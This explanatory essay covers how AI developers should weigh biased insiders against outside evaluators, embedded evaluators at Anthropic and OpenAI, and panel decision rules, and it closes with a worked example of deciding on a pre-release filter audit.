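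A company may also publish something more reassuring than its private assessment. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup factor just below 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

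The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks the company already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When estimates are this close to a threshold, a slight bias in the people who make them can determine whether the company reports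 crossing it.

### When does a biased insider beat unbiased outsiders?

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new kind of attack will get past its filter. One of its experts has seen the internal logs, so the expert's errors have a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. But the expert helped build the filter, and underestimates its failure rate by 10 points on average. The expert's mean squared error is 5² + 10² = 125.

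The developer could instead ask eight unbiased outsiders. They know less, so each has a standard deviation of 20, and their errors correlate at 0.25. The expected squared error of their average is

400 × (1 + 7 × 0.25)/8 = 137.5.

The biased expert is therefore slightly more accurate than the panel. But if the expert's errors are independent of the panel's, averaging the two estimates is much better than using either. This halves the expert's bias to 5 points and divides the sum of the two variances by four:

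5² + (25 + 137.5)/4 = 65.6.

A larger bias changes the result.

| Expert's bias (points) | Expert alone | Eight outsiders | Equal mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 137.5 | 40.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 137.5 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 125 | 137.5 | 65.6 |
| 15 | 250 | 137.5 | 96.9 |
| 20 | 425 | 137.5 | 140.6 |
| 30 | 925 | 137.5 | 265.6 |

The equal mix is the best of the three options if the expert's bias is between about 4.6 and 19.7 points. Following the expert is best below that range, and following the outsiders is best above it. A badly biased expert can still be useful if the developer gives them less weight. At a bias of 20 points, giving the expert about a quarter of the weight produces an expected squared error of 104, compared with 137.5 for the outsiders alone.

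If the developer knew the size of the bias, it could add 10 points to the expert's estimate and get an expected squared error of 25, but it usually knows at most the direction. It can estimate the size by comparing the expert's past estimates with later test results, but this works only for questions that tests can answer.

The example also assumes that the outsiders don't pick up the expert's bias. If relying on the developer's published figures makes their average 5 points too low, their expected squared error rises to 162.5 and the equal mix's rises to 96.9.

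An outsider with an insider's information might do as well alone as the equal mix does. If access to that information reduced an unbiased evaluator's standard deviation from 20 to 8, their expected squared error would be 64, slightly below that of the mix.

### Giving outsiders inside access

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had given a team from METR this access. It argues that it can't publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and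 admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. This section takes the terms of Apollo's agreement from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

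| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information and, in general, model architecture | Information it can't provide for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
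| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence |
| Can the evaluators criticise or explain the limits publicly? | Yes | Yes |

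OpenAI's other assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviours such as deception. Goodfire will study models' inner workings. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire's role closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

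Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and no log shows it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees,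 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This access matters because casual conversations are where an outsider would learn of problems that nobody thought to include in the agreed scope.

Evaluators can also compare companies, which employees can't easily do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Embedding evaluators in companies may make such comparisons harder. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such rules protect trade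 secrets, but they also prevent an evaluator from noticing that one company still relies on a safeguard that failed at another.

### Redactions, fees and the choice of evaluator

Readers may be unable to check an assessor's conclusions even when the assessor is free to publish them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risk. He adds that this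 assessment was separate from the new embedded programme.

McCandlish's argument may be correct, but a reader who can't see the evidence has to defer to METR instead of Anthropic. Asking five more experts to read the redacted report would add little, because they couldn't check the missing evidence either. A second evaluator with the same access as METR would add much more.

An earlier METR review had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. But an unused veto can still influence a report, because authors may leave out what they expect the company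 to reject.

According to the Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published in early October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. CNA reports that Anthropic has three tiers of access and that evaluators in the lowest, including SecureBio, still need its permission to publish. SecureBio's biology specialists therefore have weaker publication rights than METR's generalist team, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding them.

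Evaluators are also funded differently. Boston 25 News reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

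Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. If developers invite back only the evaluators who were easiest to work with, those who remain may be more lenient as a group, even if none of them has changed their views. An independent body that assigned evaluators to companies would remove this pressure without needing to give evaluators more access than they have now.

### What may keep insiders quiet

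On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

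Fear of dismissal can have the same effect. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher for mishandling confidential information, but the researcher says the real reason was talking to an evaluator. Outsiders may be unable to tell who is right, because a company can enforce confidentiality rules for good reasons or use them to punish critics. Employees who believe the researcher may say less to evaluators, even if the company's account is accurate.

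A panel's estimate can be biased if some members stay silent, even if everyone who speaks is honest. Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers. Five think a filter fails 4 times in 100, and five think it fails 12 times. The average of all ten estimates is 8. If all five optimists speak but only one pessimist does, the average of the answers is about 5.3. The developer could reduce this problem by having an outside body collect the estimates anonymously, though in a team of ten, colleagues may still guess who gave which answer.

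Even if all ten spoke, a regulator deferring to the insiders would still have to choose which ones, because half of them think the filter fails three times as often as the other half do. If the regulator followed the company's official position, it would be deferring to the executives who approved that position, who may not have tested the filter themselves.

### How the choice of experts changes the answer

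Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The respondents, about two thirds of them academics, rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
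| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Across all respondents, the average for the first statement was 3.13, slightly toward agreement. If the three groups in the table had counted equally, it would have been 2.80, slightly toward disagreement. Whoever assembles a panel could therefore change its verdict just by changing how many people they invite from each group.

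The sample is small and includes only ten safety researchers, most of whom took part through the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey. Their averages suggest that only seven of them rated these statements. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety or unusually irritated by it.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew various technical ideas. All of them knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Fifty-eight percent were just as unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable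 than their supervisors. Safety researchers knew these ideas better but were less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts.

Respondents who knew more about safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

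Field had respondents read one of four short passages about AI, chosen at random, and found no clear change in their views. This suggests that a developer can't make up for a one-sided panel by handing out a briefing paper, although an experiment with a few minutes of reading doesn't show what years of study would do.

Respondents to a survey of AI safety leaders were much more worried. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent gave a 25 percent chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

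The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to automate more than 90 percent of jobs by 2033. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for a milestone that should have been easier to reach because it excluded physical work. The questions differ in other ways, but the difference in who answered them probably explains much of the 17-year gap.

The organisers acknowledged that most people who attend such a summit already think these risks deserve dedicated work. One critic went further, arguing that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then given them essays by prominent members of the same circle. Some of those essays called for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents favoured that. An organiser replied that attendees had themselves voted for many of the essays, and that many attendees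 had probably answered before reading them.

Even this like-minded group disagreed about priorities. Respondents who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of AI systems themselves taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. The organisers asked how people working on these threats should spend additional resources, so the answers don't rate any company's safeguards. But a panel's advice on safeguards could also depend on how many of its members expect rapid progress.

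Selection doesn't prove a group wrong. People who study a danger may worry because they know more about it, and company staff may be less keen than academics on notifying governments because they know what it involves. A developer can limit selection effects by setting the entry requirement before it knows the candidates' views. For example, it could invite everyone who has broken a comparable filter, whatever they think about catastrophic risk, and report the answers of company staff and outsiders both separately and together.

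## Which decisions call for a panel and which for one expert?

If a reviewer finds a request that gets past a safety filter, anyone can type in the request and see how the model responds. Whether the filter has a flaw is therefore a *demonstrable question*, meaning that whoever finds the right answer can show others that it is right. One person who can do so should settle the question without a vote, and it hardly matters who employs that person or how many colleagues thought the filter was sound.

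### When one correct member is enough

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' work combines. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe several of his types in *Group Performance and Leadership* (2012). In an additive task, such as pulling a weight, the members' efforts add up. In a conjunctive task everyone has to succeed, so a roped party of climbers moves only as fast as its slowest member. In a disjunctive task the group has to choose one of its members' proposals, so it can do as well as its best member.

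A search for a flaw succeeds if any one reviewer finds it, so adding reviewers improves the chance of success. Keeping a model's weights secret is closer to a task where everyone has to succeed, because one careless employee can leak them, so it helps to give fewer people access.

A group does as well as its best member only if the others recognise the right answer when they see it. Patrick Laughlin spent decades studying when they do. *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, by Massolo and Traversi, summarises his finding that the easier an answer is to demonstrate, the fewer members need to have it before the group adopts it. One correct member is enough for a mathematical or logical problem, a pattern Laughlin called "truth wins". Some other problems need two correct members, and matters of judgement need a majority of about two thirds.

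In one of Laughlin's experiments, people had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers by proposing equations and seeing the results. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports that groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead asked people to discover a hidden rule. Groups of four were only as good as the second-best of four individuals at finding the rule, but they matched the best individual at rejecting wrong rules.

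Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave participants a short puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people think it is impossible to tell, and only 22 percent of participants solved the puzzle alone. All 11 groups with at least one solver adopted the right answer, and in five of them a single person persuaded everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member was not a solver.

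A group doesn't always adopt the right answer when only one member has it. When Massolo and Traversi asked groups of students whether arguments were logically valid, groups with only one correct member got the right answer 27 percent of the time. The students could only answer "valid" or "invalid", so some of these lone members had probably guessed and couldn't explain why they were right. When the arguments were about abortion, the groups' answers fitted a majority vote better than "truth wins", where one correct member is enough, even though the questions were still purely logical. People on a safety panel who care whether a model is released may behave the same way.

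Rank can also keep a group from accepting the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment by Paul Torrance with three-man US Air Force crews, in which one member had solved the problem beforehand. Crews rejected the right answer one time in ten when it came from the pilot, who had the highest status, and one time in three when it came from the gunner, who had the lowest. Nate Meikle, a management researcher, says in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) that people may want to please their boss more than they want the right answer.

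A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing the finder's claim instead of making the finder persuade anybody. The finder writes down the request, and a second team tries it without knowing who sent it. If the filter fails again, the flaw is real.

### Ten reviewers and one flaw

Suppose a filter has a serious flaw, and ten reviewers search it independently, each with a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so at least one of them finds it about 89 percent of the time. But a majority finds it only 0.6 percent of the time, so a developer that acted only when most reviewers agreed there was a flaw would release almost every flawed filter.

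Reviewers can also raise a false alarm about a filter that works, perhaps by misreading a harmless answer as dangerous. If each of the ten has a 2 percent chance of doing so, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one will.

| What the developer requires before acting | Real flaws caught | Sound filters wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 89% | 18% |
| Two alarms | 62% | 1.6% |
| Three alarms | 32% | 0.1% |
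| Six alarms (a majority) | 0.6% | Almost none |
| One alarm, confirmed by a check | 85% | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that a check confirms 95 percent of real flaws and wrongly confirms 2 percent of false alarms. Checking a single alarm works much better than waiting for a second reviewer to raise one, because most reviewers miss most flaws, so their silence is weak evidence that there is no flaw. Each reviewer should therefore have a temporary veto, which stops the release until somebody has checked the alarm.

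Checks matter even more when flaws are rare. If 10 in 100 filters have a serious flaw, the reviewers will raise alarms about roughly 9 of those 10 and 16 of the 90 sound ones, so nearly two thirds of the alarms will be false. A developer that treated every alarm as proof would soon learn to ignore them.

The 89 percent figure depends on the reviewers searching in different ways. Suppose they all use the same methods, and those methods cannot reveal half of all serious flaws. If each reviewer has a 40 percent chance of finding any of the other flaws, each still finds 20 percent of the total, but the ten together find only 50 percent. Adding ninety more reviewers who use the same methods would not improve on that, whereas adding one who uses a different method could, because that reviewer might find flaws the others cannot.

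### Estimates without a proof

If five experts estimate the chance of a serious incident, nobody can show the others that 3 percent is right and 8 percent is wrong, so the group can't recognise its best member. Collins's *Group deliberation* cites a 1997 review by Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie, who concluded that groups tend to judge more accurately than their typical member but less accurately than their best one.

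This is why the default for estimates is to average the answers of about five good experts, who give their final estimates separately even if they have discussed the question.

A developer would need unusual evidence to justify following one expert instead of a panel, such as a long, recent record of far smaller errors than everyone else's on similar questions. Following one expert may also make sense when the other panel members all rely on that expert's work, since their answers add almost nothing. If one expert has seen confidential test results, sharing those results with the rest of the panel is usually better than following that expert alone.

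### Why a bigger vote can be a worse one

Experts sometimes have to choose between categories, such as when they decide whether a model belongs in a company's high-risk class. Panels usually make such choices by vote, and a larger panel isn't always better. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos used mathematics and simulations to show that moderate-sized groups often have the highest average accuracy when they face questions of varying difficulty.

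The jury theorem explains why, because adding members makes a majority vote less reliable on questions that most members are likely to get wrong. Suppose 80 percent of a panel's questions are easy, and each member gets them right 90 percent of the time. The other 20 percent are misleading, and each member gets them right only 40 percent of the time.

| Members voting | Easy questions right | Misleading questions right | All questions right |
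|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 85.7% |
| 15 | Almost 100% | 21% | 84.3% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 2% | 80.4% |

A panel of five already gets nearly all the easy questions right, so adding members mostly makes it worse at the misleading ones. With 101 members, the panel is hardly better than one member chosen at random. This happens when members' accuracy is further above 50 percent on the easy questions than below it on the misleading ones. If no questions were misleading, the largest panel would be the most accurate.

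*The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, reports that panels of five to seven members are likely to do best on such choices. Many real committees are not much larger, such as the central bank boards of 5 to 12 people and juries of 6 to 15 listed in Galesic (2017). But the result comes from models of independent voters, and the best size depends on the mix of questions, which a developer can only guess. The result is therefore a good reason not to expand a voting panel from 7 members to 50, but it is too rough to justify choosing 7 over 9.

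The result doesn't apply to averages. Galesic notes that averages become more accurate as a diverse group grows, so a developer that wants to use a large panel should ask for probabilities and average them before assigning a category.

### When there is no time for a panel

Waiting for a better decision has a cost. Suppose an executive deciding alone would choose wrongly 20 percent of the time and a panel 10 percent of the time. If a wrong choice costs $10 million, the panel's lower error rate saves $1 million on average. If each day of delay costs $300,000, the executive should wait for the panel if it needs three days but not if it needs four.

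Urgent decisions often call for a quick panel rather than no panel. A Delphi study takes weeks, but an executive can message five people for numerical estimates and average them within an hour.

Some decisions can't wait even that long. Suppose a reviewer raises an alarm about a model that is already in use. As in the example above, about 35 percent of such alarms are real. A real flaw would do $2 million of harm a day, a check takes two days, and switching off the affected feature costs $100,000 a day. Leaving the feature on during the check costs $1.4 million on average, while switching it off costs $200,000. The engineer on duty should therefore be able to switch it off without asking anyone.

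An engineer who decides alone to switch off a feature will often be wrong, but the company can reverse the mistake by switching it back on. Nobody can take back a model's weights once a company has released them for anyone to download. A single person should therefore have more freedom to pause something than to release it.

### Who should decide what a risk is worth?

*Voting, deliberation and truth* distinguishes three kinds of reason for choosing a decision procedure, and no procedure does best on all three. The reasons can be practical, such as speed, epistemic, which concern whether the answer is likely to be true, or procedural, such as fairness.

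The epistemic reasons for choosing a panel or one expert mostly don't apply when the question is how much risk the public should bear for a useful product, because nobody can check the answers against a true value. Some philosophers think that moral questions have true answers, but even they have no list of known correct answers against which to score a panel.

Who should decide also depends on fairness and accountability. If an incident would mostly harm people outside the company, the company's managers shouldn't be the only ones to decide how much that harm counts. Legislators and regulators can set a limit on behalf of the public, and the company's board can choose a stricter one. A panel that includes people who would bear the risk can help by reporting what they care about, but its members' technical skill is no reason to give it the final decision.

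People find it hard to keep the two kinds of judgement apart. In July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked outside advisers only whether there was substantial evidence that a treatment worked for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting condition. They voted 9–3 against, according to BioSpace's *FDA advisers vote against approval of Capricor’s DMD therapy*. The question's wording frustrated Cynthia Tifft, a physician, but she voted no because the evidence was weak. Debra Dunn, a patient advocate, had doubts about the evidence but voted yes, and mentioned that the families had no alternative. If the agency had asked about the evidence and the families' needs separately, it would have learned more from both advisers.

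### Splitting the choice without contradicting yourself

A developer that splits a decision into parts must then combine the answers, and majority votes can make this impossible. Suppose three experts consider whether customers should have to prove their identity before using a model's advanced biology features.

| Expert | Is the threat real? | Would the checks work? | Adopt the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
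| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each expert wants the checks only if the threat is real and the checks would work. A majority accepts each of these reasons, yet a majority rejects the checks. This is the discursive dilemma, as in the five experts' vote on an audit. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces it to work on courts by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. In that work, a majority of judges agrees that a contract forbade an action, and a majority agrees that the defendant did it, yet a majority finds the defendant not liable.

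The problem can arise when a group votes on three or more claims that can't all be true together, even though any smaller set of them can. It can't arise when the group votes on a single yes-or-no question. Adding experts won't necessarily help, because the problem can occur even in a panel of three hundred.

As with the audit, the result depends on what the group votes on. A direct vote on the checks gives a no, but a vote on the reasons gives a yes. List calls the first a conclusion-based rule and the second a premise-based rule.

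The premise-based rule is much better at adopting practices that are worth adopting. Suppose the threat is real, the checks would work, and each expert has an independent 70 percent chance of being right about each. An expert supports the checks only if they get both questions right, which happens 49 percent of the time. With three such experts, a direct vote adopts the checks 48.5 percent of the time and the premise-based rule 61.5 percent. With 101 experts, the premise-based rule adopts them almost every time, but the direct vote falls to 42 percent because each expert is slightly more likely to oppose the checks than to support them.

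The premise-based rule, in which experts vote on the reasons, leads to a few more mistakes in the other direction. If the checks would work but the threat is not real, three experts wrongly adopt them 17 percent of the time when they vote on the reasons and 11 percent when they vote directly. The premise-based rule is the better choice when missing a useful safeguard is worse than adopting an unnecessary one.

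Voting on each reason separately requires a complete list of reasons. If the third expert also thinks the checks would invade customers' privacy, a panel that votes only on the threat and the checks' effectiveness will ignore that objection. Whoever writes the questions therefore has a lot of influence, so the experts should see a draft and be able to add to it. Yes-or-no answers also don't show how serious the threat is or how well the checks would work, so the developer should ask for estimates where it can.

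Letting one person decide everything also avoids contradictions. List calls this solution degenerate and unappealing because it ignores everyone else. But it becomes more attractive if a panel first answers the separate questions and that person has to use the panel's answers.

### A panel that advises and an official who decides

The FDA works roughly this way. Its advisory committees consist mostly of outside experts, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. They usually vote, but the agency doesn't have to follow their advice.

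*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined the agency's prescription drug committees from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the agency had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes (88 percent). For new drugs, the results depended on when the researchers measured them.

| When measured | Votes for approval that the FDA followed | Votes against approval that the FDA followed |
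|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, it typically did so almost two years later, and new evidence may have emerged by then. The second row may therefore overstate how lenient the agency was compared with its advisers. After one year there were 30 disagreements, and in 22 of them the agency had held back a drug its advisers supported.

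That fits an earlier study. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the agency departed from its committees' advice 22 percent of the time between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those cases. It departed more often when the committee was divided, which makes sense because an 8–7 vote gives an official much less reason to set aside their own view than a 15–0 vote does.

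High agreement doesn't show that the advisers were right, or even that they influenced the agency. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the agency, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on committees that the agency has arranged to get the answer it wants. Evidence on the last possibility is limited. About half the members at a typical meeting are temporary. If officials filled those seats with people who shared their views, temporary members should have agreed with the agency more often than permanent ones. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports agreement of 87.5 percent for temporary members and 80.7 percent for permanent ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

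Officials can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The FDA held 50 of these advisory committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. In 2025 it went against its advisers three times out of seven, compared with 16 percent of the time from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend. The FDA then held no meetings on drugs for nine months, until April 2026, as McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*.

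An AI developer that copies this arrangement should therefore decide in advance which events require a panel, such as any release of a model above a certain capability level. Someone other than the deciding executive should choose the panel's members. The executive should be free to act more cautiously than the panel advises, but should have to publish reasons for acting less cautiously. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, after its advisory panel had voted almost unanimously against it, the decision damaged trust in the agency, partly because many people found its reasons inadequate.

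### Working through an audit before release

Suppose the developer with the weapons filter has to decide whether to commission an outside audit of the filter before releasing the model. The audit would delay the release by two months and cost $5 million, including lost sales.

| Part of the decision | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Can anyone get past the filter now? | Any reviewer whose result a second team can reproduce |
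| How likely is a serious incident, and how much would an audit reduce the risk? | Five experts, whose estimates the developer averages |
| How much should harm to the public count? | The board, within any limits set by law |
| Does the audit go ahead? | One named executive |
| Should a feature stay on after an alarm? | The engineer on duty, until a team has checked |

The developer starts with the flaws, because fixing one may change all the other answers. Ten reviewers search the filter, and only one of them finds a request that gets through. Once a second team reproduces it that afternoon, the developer fixes the flaw without holding a vote.

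The reviewers then search again and find nothing. If the chance that another serious flaw remained was 50 percent before this search, it is now about 10 percent, provided the reviewers search independently. If they share methods that can't reveal half of all flaws, as in the earlier example, the chance is still about 33 percent. An outside auditor helps most in the second case, but only if the auditor uses different methods.

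Next, the developer picks five experts with good records on similar questions. One, an engineer who helped build the filter, has useful knowledge but may be biased, so the other four come from elsewhere. All five see the reviewers' results, discuss them, then privately answer two questions.

| Expert | Chance of a serious incident in the first year | Share of that risk an audit would remove | Reduction in percentage points |
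|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Second | 1% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Third | 1% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 2% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Fifth | 3% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Average | 1.5% | 30% | 0.33 |

Multiplying the average answers to the two questions gives a reduction of 0.45 percentage points, but averaging each expert's own reduction gives 0.33. The results differ because the experts who see the most danger expect the least from an audit. The 0.33 figure is better if each expert has a coherent picture and one of them is right, while 0.45 is better if their errors on the two questions are unrelated. The developer can calculate both and see whether the choice between them matters.

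Before seeing these numbers, the board has to decide how much a serious incident should count, because otherwise directors could choose a figure that gave the answer they wanted. Suppose an incident would cost the company $500 million in damages and lost business, but would do $2 billion of harm in total. If the board counts only the company's losses, the audit is worth between $1.65 million and $2.25 million, less than its price. If it counts all the harm, the audit is worth between $6.6 million and $9 million, more than its price. In each case, both ways of combining the estimates lead to the same decision, so the decision depends on whose losses the board counts.

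The board decides to count all the harm, and the executive commissions the audit. The executive could have released the model without an audit only by explaining publicly why the estimates or the board's figure did not apply. If the audit had cost $15 million, it would not have been worth the money even with all the harm counted. The developer could then have looked for a cheaper source of different methods, such as a two-week search by specialists who had never worked with its reviewers.
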